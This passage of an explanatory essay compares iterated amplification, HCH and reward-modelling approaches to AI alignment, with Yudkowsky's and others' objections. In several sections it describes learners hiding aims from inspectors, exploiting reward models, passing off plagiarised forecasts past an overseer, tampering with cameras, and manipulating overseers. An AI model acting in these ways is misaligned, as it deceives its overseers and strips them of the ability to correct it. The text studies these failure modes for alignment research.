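Christiano and colleagues say that iterated amplification avoids having to build such a model of human thinking. It gives the official assistants who can lay out the full costs, the interest rates and the reasons for caring less about later years. She may then say that she meant to count later costs at half, or she may change her mind. *X* learns from whatever she decides, so nobody has to work out which of her habits are errors.

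This doesn't recover her true goal from the data either. It assumes instead that a conclusion she reaches with more help has more authority than one she reaches alone. That seems reasonable, and people often treat their own second thoughts that way. But if she is still biased after all the help, *X* will copy her bias.

### Why the assisted person should stay ahead

*X* can keep improving only as long as the amplified system gives it something better to imitate. Christiano and colleagues call this the key assumption and support it by comparing copies of *X* to a team of people. Organisations often do far better than individuals, and a team of copies should be easier to run in three ways.

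The collaboration can be very inefficient. If ten agents together perform only "10% better" than one, *X* can still learn from their answers. The extra computation is needed only during training, because *X* afterwards answers in a single run.

If the help improved performance by exactly 10 percent and *X* matched the amplified system after every round, *X*'s performance would double in a little over seven rounds. If *X* fell 5 percent short of the system it copied, each round would multiply its performance by 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and doubling would take about sixteen rounds. A shortfall of more than about 9 percent would make *X* worse with every round. "Help at all" is therefore enough only if copying loses less than the help adds. Anthony and colleagues describe the same two quantities in expert iteration. The gap between apprentice and expert limits how much the apprentice can gain in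 one round, and the quality of the copying determines how much of that gain it gets.

The copies can also work one after another. Some tasks are hard to divide because each step depends on the last. For example, the positions of the depots may depend on the route. A human team gains little from extra members on such a task. *H* can wait for one copy to choose the route and then give that copy's answer to the next.

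Finally, the copies shouldn't have careers, departments or budgets to protect. Training rewards each copy only for solving the problem it receives, so Christiano and colleagues expect none of the office politics and conflicting preferences that managers face. This reason relies more on the argument's conclusion than the other two do. Copies of *X* will lack rival interests only if training has given *X* the aim the designers intended, which is part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

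The researchers argue that the assisted human's lead over *X* should last even when *X* is better than *H* at almost everything. Some copies of *X* answer subquestions, and a final copy uses their replies to answer the original question. The researchers argue that this copy will outperform one without the replies, however capable *X* is, so the lead doesn't depend on *H*'s ability. A sophisticated *X* could even choose the subquestions.

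The argument depends on the replies containing something the final copy wouldn't have worked out unaided. A weak *X* will often need the help, but a strong one may already answer similar subquestions internally, so the gain from asking them could shrink towards zero. Experiments are needed to measure how quickly the gain shrinks as *X* gets stronger.

### HCH as the judgment being learned

If the amplified system does stay ahead, *X* needs a destination as well as a direction. That destination is HCH, the endless hierarchy of people consulting copies of themselves. Christiano, writing under his username as paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, calls the person Hugh and has him consult his copies through a question-answering machine. In the notation of amplification:

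HCH = Amplify^H(HCH)

Training pushes *X* towards Amplify^H(X). If *X* ever matched it perfectly on every question, *X* would satisfy the same equation.

The equation has a single solution if Hugh always passes on smaller questions than he received, because every chain of questions then ends with one he can answer alone. But if Hugh forwards a question unchanged and repeats the reply, any answer from the machine satisfies the equation. For example, if the machine answers "42", Hugh also answers "42", so the machine has imitated him perfectly. When a commenter asked about strange solutions of this kind, paulfchristiano agreed that they can exist and said that somebody would have to do work to rule them out.

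Christiano offered HCH as a definition of "a human's enlightened judgment", which is roughly what someone would conclude after thinking for as long as necessary with all the help they could use. HCH requires only ordinary people answering questions, linked in a particular way, while most other attempts to define this judgment require a theory of what ideal reflection is or which human tendencies are errors. Its proponents can therefore treat HCH's judgment as the goal *X* is learning, even though nobody can write that goal down.

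Hubinger gives another reason to like HCH as a target. It consists entirely of people, whom its designers can choose and instruct, so it should be possible to ensure that all the effort to find good answers comes from human reasoning. He adds that much depends on who the people are and how they do the work.

Proponents also think HCH could be very capable. One commenter proposed a limited version with ten levels, where each person has a day to think and can ask ten questions of the level below. This adds up to about 1.1 billion days of work, or roughly three million years. Christiano guessed that, depending on the person, such a group could start without knowing calculus and discover general relativity, if the copies had a somewhat stronger way of passing information to each other. He admitted that most people are less optimistic.

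Real systems can only aim to approximate HCH. For a prediction algorithm P, Christiano defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Nobody could collect examples of the full HCH, but developers can collect examples for HCHᴾ by recording a real person working with the current predictor, as iterated amplification does. The drawback is that the person gets advice from an imperfect predictor instead of an ideal human hierarchy.

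HCHᴾ can't be more capable than P. Christiano hopes it could match P while remaining faithful to the person's considered judgment, but his intuition was that it probably wouldn't be as capable. He was more hopeful about a version in which a reinforcement learner maximises the evaluation of a person who can consult that same learner. This corresponds to approval-based amplification, in which the amplified system scores *X*'s answers instead of supplying answers to copy. Christiano has called maximising the overseer's approval his preferred approach to distillation. The standard is still implicit in an assisted person's judgment, but the learner has a score to maximise, so it might find answers that impress the person without being good, which imitation was supposed to prevent.

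He also saw a tension in how guarded the person should be. Someone who distrusts the machine's suggestions and ignores anything hard to follow makes the system less capable but more likely to serve that person's interests. It is an open question whether a prudent enough person can make the system both capable and likely to serve their interests.

### Trying to do what the user wants

In his interview with Filan, Christiano defined alignment, or more exactly intent alignment, as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do", which is a weaker requirement than always getting things right. Iterated amplification is meant to prevent catastrophic actions that a system takes on purpose. Christiano has rejected the stronger description of it as a way to prevent catastrophic mistakes.

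Suppose *X* recommends a tram line because it overestimated how many people will ride it. The city may waste a lot of money, but *X* was trying to help. If *X* instead hides a fault in the tram design because it wants the city to choose that design, it has failed in the way Christiano worries about, even if the trams run well.

Intent alignment is also about what the user wants in general, rather than a fixed list of instructions. If *X* had only learned to favour trams, it would keep favouring them after the city changed its mind. A system that tries to give the city what it wants would change its recommendation, and would have a reason to ask when the city's wishes were unclear. If the city wants to be able to correct the system and stay in charge, such a system will also try to be corrigible, meaning it leaves its overseers able to do both.

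An aligned system could still contribute to a disaster through incompetence. Christiano responds that safety depends on how people use a system as well as on what it is trying to do. They can make a well-meaning system more competent, or keep it away from jobs where a mistake would be catastrophic, as they would with a well-meaning human assistant.

This makes the claim easier to defend but harder to test. A wrong passenger forecast may look the same whether *X* made an honest mistake or was trying to steer the decision, so checking *X*'s answers isn't always enough to tell which kind of system training has produced.

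### What has to hold for people and for learning

Hubinger separates the conditions that depend on HCH, which are mostly claims about people, from those that depend on what training produces. Each group has a condition about the system's ability and another about its goal.

| | For the ability | For the goal |
|---|---|---|
| About people | People can split hard tasks so that the replies improve their answers | A person's judgment with unlimited help is worth following |
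| About learning | A network can learn to give the amplified system's answers directly | The network goes on answering by the standard it learned, including when nobody checks |

If people can't split the tasks that matter into smaller ones, *X* catches up with the amplified system and stops improving. Hubinger's example is a problem that takes a flash of insight no tree of people can reproduce. The city would be left with an assistant about as good as its planners, which is disappointing but not dangerous in itself. The result could be worse if people can split only some of the tasks. If forecasting and persuasion are easy to split but weighing the interests of different riders isn't, *X* would become much better at arguing for a design than at judging whether the city should want it.

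If the assisted person's judgment is bad, better training only makes *X* copy the bad judgment more exactly. Tests that compare *X* with the amplified system would still give excellent results, because the fault is in the system *X* is trained to match. Any remedy has to start with the choice of people and the instructions they follow, which is a value judgment the designers have to make themselves.

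If a network can't learn the amplified system's knowledge, the immediate loss is again one of ability. Its developers are left with the slower system, which may cost too much to compete with rivals trained in other ways. Hubinger expects imitation of human language to be competitive for work that is mainly thinking, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control.

*X* could still predict the amplified system's answers well throughout training but have some other aim and act on it later. Hubinger proposes that the amplified system inspect *X* for signs of deception every time *X*'s training target changes. The inspecting system is always at least as strong as any system that *X* has learned to copy. But *X* could become stronger than the inspector by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and hiding a deception may be easier than detecting one. Hubinger suggests checking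 a simpler property instead, namely whether *X* chooses its answers by how closely they match a fixed standard, such as what HCH would say, or by their consequences.

A hidden aim would do more damage here than in ordinary imitation learning. A fault in a program that copies a careful driver doesn't affect how the driver drives. In iterated amplification, copies of *X* advise the person whose answers train the next *X*, so a fault in *X* can change those answers.

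## The case for an explicit reward

Supporters of explicit rewards agree that the standard for a good transit system is in people's heads, and they don't claim anyone can write it down. They would learn a score from people's judgments and train the learner to maximise it. Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind gave the fullest early statement of this approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which appeared within weeks of OpenAI's announcement of iterated amplification.

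### Judging is often easier than doing

Leike and colleagues assume that a program can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, much as most people learn to read one another's. They also assume that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, a passenger can tell that a timetable leaves her stranded every evening without being able to write a better one.

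The second assumption has a formal counterpart in computer science. With known algorithms, finding a round trip that visits each of 64 stations exactly once can take exponential time in the worst case, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following its 64 links and ticking off the stations. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are quick to check, and Leike and colleagues take this as support for their assumption. It supports the assumption only by analogy, because the check relies on an exact definition of a round trip, which no wrong trip can meet. A planner judging a transit design has no such definition and may mistake a bad design for a good one.

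They also name an exception. Judging a yes-or-no answer to "should the city build the tram line?" is as hard as giving one. They would also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. That helps less if the learner is good at writing convincing explanations for wrong answers, and training on people's judgments creates an incentive to develop that skill.

A demonstrator also has to know which actions lead to a good result, which may come much later. Working this out, such as finding which moves won a game of Go, is called the credit assignment problem. A learner that relies on the demonstrator's solution typically ends up not far above the demonstrator's level. With a score, people judge only the result, and the learner works out how to reach it.

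### From comparisons to a score

People tend to be bad at giving a learner numerical rewards directly. They find it easier to say which of two attempts is better, and in 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues used such comparisons to train agents on Atari games and simulated movement tasks. In this approach, a second network, the reward model, gives each attempt a score, r. A standard formula turns the scores of two attempts, A and B, into the probability that a person will prefer A:

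P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time; if it is 3 higher, 95 percent. When a person chooses B instead, training lowers A's score relative to B's. After enough comparisons, the model can score attempts that nobody has judged, and the agent trains on those scores. *Reward engineering*, an essay on Arbital, also recommends replacing human feedback with a model's predictions when the feedback is too expensive to collect often.

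The reward model and the agent train at the same time, so people keep comparing the agent's latest attempts and can correct the reward model when the agent finds a flaw in it. In early experiments where researchers stopped updating the reward model, agents learned to exploit it.

Leike and colleagues describe this as separating the "What?" from the "How?". Developers who understand the reward model know what the agent is optimising for. They can keep the same reward model when they switch to a more capable agent, and when something goes wrong they can ask whether the score or the agent caused the problem. Imitative amplification doesn't allow this, because *X*'s standard and skill are mixed together in the same network. But the advantage depends on understanding the reward model, which is usually a large neural network too. Even with a correct score, the agent may perform badly because it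 explores too little to discover which behaviour scores well.

In principle, a suitable reward function exists for any task that an agent can do acceptably. It could reward the agent every few steps if everything the agent has done so far is acceptable. Leike and colleagues leave open whether a network can learn such a function from a practical amount of feedback.

### Methods nobody would demonstrate

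In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. A program that only predicted human players would almost never have chosen it, whereas a learner that maximises its chance of winning needs only to discover that the move works.

The boat that circled in a lagoon used the same freedom. Both solutions were unexpected and scored well, so no one could tell the brilliant one from the degenerate one by score alone. For Leike and colleagues, the difference is what the user intended, so they want to learn the scoring from users.

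Iterated amplification can also teach *X* things that an unaided person would not demonstrate. *X* could learn Move 37 if *H* and the copies of *X* found it together, but they would have to do so by splitting the problem and combining the replies. In reward training, the learner can find the move by chance, and a person or rule only has to identify it as good afterwards.

### When the learner can't do what it copies

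Christiano raised a different objection to imitation in *Against mimicry*. He says a copying system is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do." For example, it won't plot to take over the world unless the person it copies would do so in its place. But this assurance holds only if the learner can match the person.

Suppose a person is training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time and takes about three seconds. In the other 5 percent, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does.

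By many natural definitions, the robot then imitates the person best by failing every time, because the person fails in 5 percent of trials but never stacks the blocks slowly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the robot's behaviour departs from the person's, is ln(1/0.05), or about 3, for a robot that always fails. It is infinite for a robot that ever does something the person never does, such as stacking slowly. But the trainer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly.

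This matters for iterated amplification because the amplified system is supposed to stay ahead of *X*. For example, the amplified system might answer hundreds of subquestions and report that a tram line will carry 41,300 passengers a day. *X* can't do that calculation in one run, but it can easily copy the confident tone and the exact-looking figure. The city would be better off if *X* gave a rough range and a warning, but the amplified system doesn't need to do that, so *X* has no example to copy. A learner trained on a score could discover the rough range if the overseer scored it above a precise but wrong number.

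The 2018 puzzles didn't expose this weakness because their answers were short. *X* gave the right number, a wrong one or a question mark, and a wrong number that resembled the right one was no more harmful than any other. The danger is greater with long plans and reports, where a learner can reproduce the easy parts but fail at the part the rest depends on.

Christiano concluded that falling back on maximisation was a sensible response, and the only one people really understood at the time. The learner could maximise either an inferred goal or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He still thought it worth trying to repair direct imitation, because maximisation has its own problems.

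### Learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human judgments also hold a learner back. Silver helped create AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They use the term "human prejudgement" for the problem that an expert usually rates an action before anyone has seen its effects. They say this usually sets a limit that the learner can't exceed, because it can't discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate.

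The explicit rewards would be grounded, meaning they come from what happened after the action. An expert can rate a cake recipe by reading it, but somebody can also bake the cake, eat it and report whether it was good. Both signals come from people, but only the person who ate the cake is reporting a consequence.

Their best evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks each step. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also argue from history that an agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People abandoned such ideas by running experiments, and they say a learner that never tests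 what it has inherited would become an echo chamber of existing knowledge.

AlphaProof shows how much a system can learn from a score when software can check every result. Software can't check a transit system's design this way, but some of the consequences are easy to measure, such as costs, delays and passenger numbers. Silver and Sutton suggest a network that takes the user's wishes and these measurements as inputs and produces a single score. The user's feedback then adjusts how the network combines the measurements, so a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of learning.

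However, the measurements don't determine how they should be weighed against each other. No sensor measures how many minutes commuters would have to save to make up for leaving people with neither a car nor a bus. The user has to supply that weighting through feedback, so the system's top-level goal is again to satisfy the user. The 2018 paper used this proxy to illustrate Goodhart's law, and Williams and Carroll showed that a learner can exploit it. Silver and Sutton reply that people can correct a bad reward step by step, as they do when they see someone gaming a target, but they concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. People also have to notice the fault while they can still do something about it.

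Delay is another difficulty, since a learner may need thousands of results and each transit system takes years to produce one. Silver and Sutton see slow feedback from the physical world as a possible safety benefit, because it may limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. They also propose that agents learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, and use it to plan. But an agent planning a transit system this way would choose designs for their predicted results, long before anyone could check the predictions.

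Experience can also enter through the assisted person. *H* can ask what happened to traffic in cities that built trams, or tell the city to run a trial bus service before deciding. *H* then uses the results as evidence, without making them the quantity the learner maximises. This answers much of the echo-chamber objection and weakens the claim about a ceiling, which applies most clearly to a rater who works alone and sees no results.

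Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their approach will increase some risks. Agents that pursue goals over long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a very advanced learner trained to imitate humans would threaten extinction, and explain why they think the arguments are wrong. If Cohen and Hutter are right, a city that accepts a less capable imitator gets some safety in return. But their conclusion doesn't automatically extend to imitating a human who takes advice from copies of the learner.

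### Helping people judge

Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, which gives human judges assistants to make up for their limits. People first train an agent, A₁, on tasks whose results they can judge unaided. A₁ then helps them judge the work of a more capable agent, A₂, which later helps them judge A₃, and so on. An assistant might summarise a long document, solve a small problem that the person has split off, or interpret what is going on inside the agent being judged.

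One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person would take far too long to read and judge every draft, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives an example closer to a transit system, an assistant that specialises in traffic planning.

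The method can handle questions that are too big for a person to check directly. Suppose A₂ proposes a timetable, x, which should get everyone home whatever disruption, y, occurs. In logical notation, the question is whether

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

holds, meaning that there is some timetable x such that, for every disruption y, everyone gets home (φ). A person can't go through every disruption. But A₁ can search for the one that does the most damage, and the person then has to check only whether people get home in that case. More agents allow more layers of "there is" and "for every". Leike and colleagues point out that mathematicians can write basically every formal statement they care about with a finite number of such layers, which suggests that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. It works only if A₁ finds the disruption that matters. If it misses a flood that would close the depot,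 the person approves a bad timetable.

People also have to split the evaluation so that it covers everything important. Suppose nobody checks how a design affects wheelchair users. In imitative amplification, *X* would learn to ignore them, as the planner does. A learner that maximises the planner's score could do worse, because it can raise its score by cutting every lift and ramp and spending the money on something the planner does check. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to split the evaluation while another looks for omissions.

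They also don't know whether small mistakes by one assistant would cause larger ones in the next agent. If people could keep these errors within bounds, the argument for safety would work like a mathematical proof by induction: the first agent is aligned, and each aligned agent helps people train another one.

### Where the standard comes from and how the learner uses it

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. The implicit-goal and explicit-reward approaches therefore have more in common than their names suggest. A designer has to decide where the standard for good behaviour comes from and whether the learner copies behaviour or maximises a score.

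| | The learner imitates | The learner maximises a score |
|---|---|---|
| **An external objective sets the standard** | Expert iteration, where a network copies a search for winning moves | Ordinary reinforcement learning, as in the boat race |
| **An assisted person sets the standard** | Imitative amplification | Approval-based amplification, including recursive reward modelling |

Reward learned from a person's comparisons is close to the bottom right-hand cell, except that the person has no assistants. Silver and Sutton's proposal starts in the top right-hand cell, and the user's feedback moves it some way down.

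Christiano and colleagues contrast their method with specifying a reward function and training an agent to maximise it. This compares the bottom left of the table with the top right, which changes both decisions at once. An argument about one decision can then easily be mistaken for an argument about the other. The boat race shows the danger of a badly chosen external objective. A person watching the boat circle could have given it a low score, and the agent could still have been trained to maximise its score. The block-stacking robot is a problem for imitation wherever the standard comes from.

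The 2018 paper is committed only to learning from an assisted person. It lists imitation as one of the simplifications in its experiments, and the researchers expected to use a learned reward in many applications. The paper's remaining objection is therefore to external objectives and crude proxies, not to rewards in general.

In approval-based amplification, *X* proposes an answer, and *H* scores it with help from copies of *X*. A reward model can learn to predict those scores, so *H* doesn't have to judge every attempt. If *H* gave a slow but stable tower 0.9 and a collapsed one 0, the robot would learn to stack slowly. *X* can also find answers that the amplified system would recognise as good but wouldn't have produced. *Reward engineering* raises the possibility of combining the benefits of imitation and approval.

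### What the overseer has to know

The price of maximising an overseer's score is that *X* gains from any mistake in the score that it can predict. *Informed oversight*, another Arbital essay, states the problem with a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A produces some output y and receives a reward B(y). B wants the reward to make A do its best by B's real standard, U(y). This works if, for every output A might produce,

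E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)]

where E_A means the average that A would expect, given everything A knows. B's scores may contain errors, as long as A can't tell in advance which outputs B will overrate. If A can tell, maximising the reward and doing good work are no longer the same thing.

B can fail to meet this condition even when B is smarter than A. Suppose A plagiarises a passenger forecast for a tram line by taking a report on another city and changing the names and a few figures. A has to find only one suitable report, but B may have to search every report that A could have used. If A absorbed the report during training, there may be no record of A looking it up. If B misses the copying, training favours the copied forecast because it scores as well as an original one and takes less work.

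*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more serious version. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that the footage shows happy people whatever is happening. The model may contain the information that the cameras will be unreliable, but people who look only at the footage can't see it. Training them to study footage more carefully wouldn't help, because they need access to the information in the model.

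Iterated amplification's key assumption, that *H* and several copies of *X* can give better answers than *X* alone, isn't enough to solve this, because *H* may still be unable to tell where a particular answer came from. *H* can ask a copy of *X* whether the forecast was plagiarised, and the copy may well have the information because it is the same network. But an honest reply would lower the score of the original answer. The training therefore has to reward *X* for revealing faults in its own work without making it better at hiding them.

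Gaps in the overseer's knowledge do less harm in imitative amplification. If *X* has information that the amplified system lacks, the answers *X* copies won't use it, and the city gets a worse forecast than it could have. In approval-based amplification, the same gap lets *X* score well with a bad forecast. Designers who choose a score over imitation accept that risk so that the learner can use more of its information.

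Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a correspondingly high target for amplified oversight, its term for using AI systems to help people supervise AI. The oversight should be as close as possible to what people would provide if they understood all the reasons for the system's output. A planner who found the tram forecast convincing would fall short of that target if she didn't know it came from a report on another city.

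## The case that amplification loses the ability or the goal

In both the imitation and reward versions of amplification, copies of the learner must greatly improve a person's judgment without changing the aim behind it. Sceptics doubt that they can do both. A group of limited helpers may never become much more capable than one of them, or it may become capable in a way that the original person can't direct.

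Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the most detailed version of this view in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He wrote it in March 2018 and published it with Christiano's replies between his paragraphs. Christiano accepted nearly all the difficulties Yudkowsky raised as real, but he thought other approaches to alignment would run into most of them too, so he preferred to work on them directly. Yudkowsky thought the difficulties meant the scheme would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence, though he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

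### Good people inside a machine they don't understand

Yudkowsky had asked Christiano what a big amplified system would look like before training compressed it into one network. Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, none of whom sees everything the system is doing. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, an English speaker sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room gives fluent Chinese replies. Searle argued that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room could understand Chinese, but he points out that the person inside still couldn't use it to order the dinner they like.

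The same would go for moral preferences. A good planner refuses to hide a flood risk only if she can tell that her step hides one. If thousands of good planners each add up a column of figures and pass on the total, their goodness doesn't affect the design, because none of them faces a choice that looks like it is about flooding.

Yudkowsky turned this into a challenge. He asked how copies of an agent could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each copy runs for one day, knows arithmetic in the morning and can understand algebra by evening. Hessian-free optimisation is a way of training neural networks that uses information about the curvature of the error without writing out the full table of second derivatives. He chose it because he knew no everyday comparison that would let somebody without calculus use the idea in a design. He could see how the agents might get there the way an "immortal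 dog" might, if it were trained to operate a simple computer and ran a program it didn't understand. But then the agents' good intentions wouldn't affect what the program was for. Even if they had permission to break the rules, they wouldn't know when to do it.

Christiano agreed that a system made of aligned parts may not be aligned, and said his argument had never assumed it would be. He thinks dangerous failures happen when some process inside a system searches for results that people don't want. His plan is to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that add ability without adding a harmful search, and repeat. The combined system would still make many mistakes, but they wouldn't come from a process searching for harmful results.

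One reader replied angrily that the pressure to misbehave is always there, since even ordinary employees have interests that differ from their employer's. Christiano answered that removing the pressure was his goal, and he hadn't claimed to have done it. He then listed three ways it could come back. The people in the system may have to run powerful searches to keep up with rival AI systems, and they may be unable to align those searches. Some patterns of thought may spread through the hierarchy simply because they are good at spreading. A simulated person may occasionally start pursuing a harmful plan, at random or in response to a particular situation.

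Yudkowsky had his own version of the first of these. With enough agents, the system might in effect search for whatever makes the agents signal approval, and he expected a search much smarter than the agents to find ways of manipulating them. Christiano agreed, and said amplification works only if people can add ability without running such a search.

So Yudkowsky's thought experiment refutes an inference that Christiano doesn't make. But Christiano still has to say which ways of combining agents are harmless. This was trivial for the 2018 puzzles, because anybody could read all of *H*'s rule and see that it contained nothing sinister. Nobody had a comparable test for a tree of a million people designing a transit system. Another reader suggested that ordinary companies fall somewhere in between. They do things no employee could do alone and behave only moderately badly, perhaps because the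 people at the top have a fair idea of the overall plan. If that's the reason, how well a tree behaves depends a good deal on whether those at the top can still follow what the rest are doing.

### Does corrigibility carry over to the whole?

Christiano wants each part of his scheme to be corrigible, which is a simpler requirement than containing a full and accurate copy of human values. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he compared this to breeding an animal for docility, which is much easier than breeding one to care about a particular complicated goal. He thought there was a reasonable chance that people could breed a race of docile superhumans using only existing basic techniques.

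Christiano was answering an analogy with evolution that Yudkowsky often uses. Natural selection favoured ancestors who spread their genes, but it produced people with hundreds of other aims and no built-in goal of spreading genes. Yudkowsky expects the same from any training process strong enough to produce general intelligence. Christiano replies that nobody was guiding evolution to prevent this, whereas a trainer can set up situations in which the intended aim and similar aims lead to different behaviour, or in which the learner seems to be unobserved. He adds that the trainer can have help from an AI system nearly as intelligent as the one in training, which keeps the gap between overseer and learner small.

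Corrigibility may also survive imperfect copying. If a slightly flawed assistant still supports correction by its overseers, it will help them find the flaw, and the next version will be a bit better. Proponents call this a broad basin of corrigibility, because systems that start out close to corrigible tend to become more so. Without such a basin, the small losses from each round of distillation could add up until the assistant is no longer corrigible.

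One commenter had argued about this with Christiano using a thought experiment in which aliens train humans to be their assistants, and the humans honestly try to help with some enormous project. Christiano thought the humans could avoid a catastrophe despite knowing so little about alien life. The commenter doubted it at first, because the humans might need to know a vast number of details about the aliens. He or she later found it more plausible, since there aren't many ways to wipe out the aliens and most are easy to spot in advance. The humans might still manipulate the aliens by accident.

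This makes a good case that a corrigible assistant can be useful without being a perfect copy of its user, but a weaker case for a system made of corrigible parts. Each part will accept correction from anyone entitled to give it, but somebody has to notice that a correction is needed. If a misleading message enters near the top of the tree, the corrigible parts lower down will faithfully carry out whatever follows from it. Corrigibility therefore helps with Yudkowsky's objection only to the extent that the overseers can see what the system is doing, and nobody can see that in a Chinese Room.

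### How exact the imitation has to be

The idea of exact imitation attracted Yudkowsky to Christiano's work. Suppose someone trains an AI system to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It's easy to test whether the program solves cubes, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile-phone signals. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. A simple score can reward a program for doing X, but not for doing only X. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would avoid the problem, because it would write only what the programmer would have written.

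Yudkowsky argues that imitating someone exactly is generally harder than outperforming them. A Go program whose play a scholar would mistake for that of Shusaku, the nineteenth-century Japanese master, would be harder to build than one that could beat him. People are far more intelligent than pocket calculators, yet they can't imitate one without pen and paper. By the same reasoning, a system that could imitate a human exactly would need human abilities on top of its own, and would probably be superintelligent. People would have to trust that system before they could start using the method to produce trustworthy AI.

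If the copy is only approximate, most of the protection can disappear, depending on how the copy falls short. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy that behaved exactly like Christiano "but 5 IQ points dumber". He would not be reassured by a copy that people can't tell apart from a human, because it could still have faults that people can't detect. He would also expect a clever adversary to find harmful outputs that differ very little, by a numerical measure, from the right ones. And the guarantee has to hold for more than copies of people, because from the second round on, the learner copies a system made of imperfect copies.

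Christiano conceded that perfect imitation was implausible, but he wasn't relying on it. He hoped instead to use informed oversight, in which a stronger system inspects the learner, and techniques for finding the situations where a learner would behave worst, or for showing that no such situations exist. With both, he said, imperfect copies would "mess up all over the place" without being dangerous. He added that he would largely consider his approach doomed if somebody convinced him that either was impossible.

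Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about an earlier idea of Christiano's, which shows how much human time and computation such protection could require. The idea was to train a million different predictors of a human, look for cases where they disagreed, and check those cases against the real human to remove dishonest predictors. Yudkowsky estimated that this could take 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day, or about 38,000 years of thought in total. Christiano believed a small fixed number of samples for each bad predictor would be enough, but he had become pessimistic about the idea for other reasons and agreed that running a million predictors would be far too slow. Yudkowsky might have accepted a roughly twentyfold slowdown. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal, because developers would choose faster and less safe systems.

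Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on this point. Language models have since shown that a program can write much like a person long before it can match one in every respect. Loose imitation is therefore the case that matters, and it doesn't guarantee safety. Imitation may still make a harmful learner less likely than training on a score would. But Christiano's defence depends on inspecting the learner, which the reward version of amplification also requires.

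### Problems that resist splitting

The alignment researcher John Wentworth raises a more basic doubt about ability. He argues that hard problems are difficult to split among people who each see only a small part. If he is right, the method could fail even if everyone involved is perfectly trustworthy.

The commenter with the aliens made a similar objection and tried to specify how small a fragment is too small. He found it plausible that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match what one scientist does in a year. He didn't believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they acted as "human transistors", carrying out a calculation that none of them understands. The difference comes from the time it takes to learn what others have already found. If that takes two days, a scientist with a week has five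 days left for new work, but one with ten minutes has none, and adding more people doesn't help. If people do work as transistors, the Chinese Room objection applies in full.

Christiano replied that no single person has to hold a whole theory in their head. One person can be responsible for constraint A, another for constraint B, and a third can reason about "whatever satisfies both A and B" without knowing the details of either. He argued that people can divide among themselves anything they can write down formally, and that intuition mainly gets them to the answer faster.

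A flash of insight is harder to divide up this way. Christiano suggested replacing it with a brute-force search through many candidate ideas, with other parts of the tree judging each one. The system then has to recognise a good idea rather than come up with it directly. But a search that wide may also turn up an idea that scores well mainly because it fools the judges, so the judging has to be secure as well as accurate.

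Another reader doubted that the state of a real investigation can be handed over at all. A scientist halfway through a project remembers which approaches failed, roughly why, and which might be worth another try. A replacement might spend their whole week absorbing this, then hand over to somebody who has to do the same. Christiano's answer was to spread that memory over many people instead of passing it from one person to the next. The full tree of people could be hopelessly slow, but this wouldn't affect real training because training never runs the full tree.

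The learner, *X*, also complicates the objection. If *X* processes the whole context, as it did in the 2018 experiments, it might well have the overall picture that each human lacks. That would help with ability, but the understanding would then be in the learner, whose goal is what's in doubt.

In 2018, Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break up even a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation without acting as transistors, and that there would be good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader asked about this two years later, he said there had been reasonable progress on some easier physics questions, but that it was much slower than he had hoped. He attributed most of the change in his views to people, institutions and the difficulty of getting things done. He also told the reader to count it as further evidence if things didn't look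 much better after another year. The missed forecast is some evidence for the sceptics, though it doesn't refute the idea.

### Small messages and security amplification

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a good deal about Christiano's scheme, posed a dilemma about how much each person in the tree should see. Someone who reads long reports can use everything they know, but a cleverly written report can mislead them. Limiting them to very short messages makes them harder to manipulate, but they may not understand enough to do the job.

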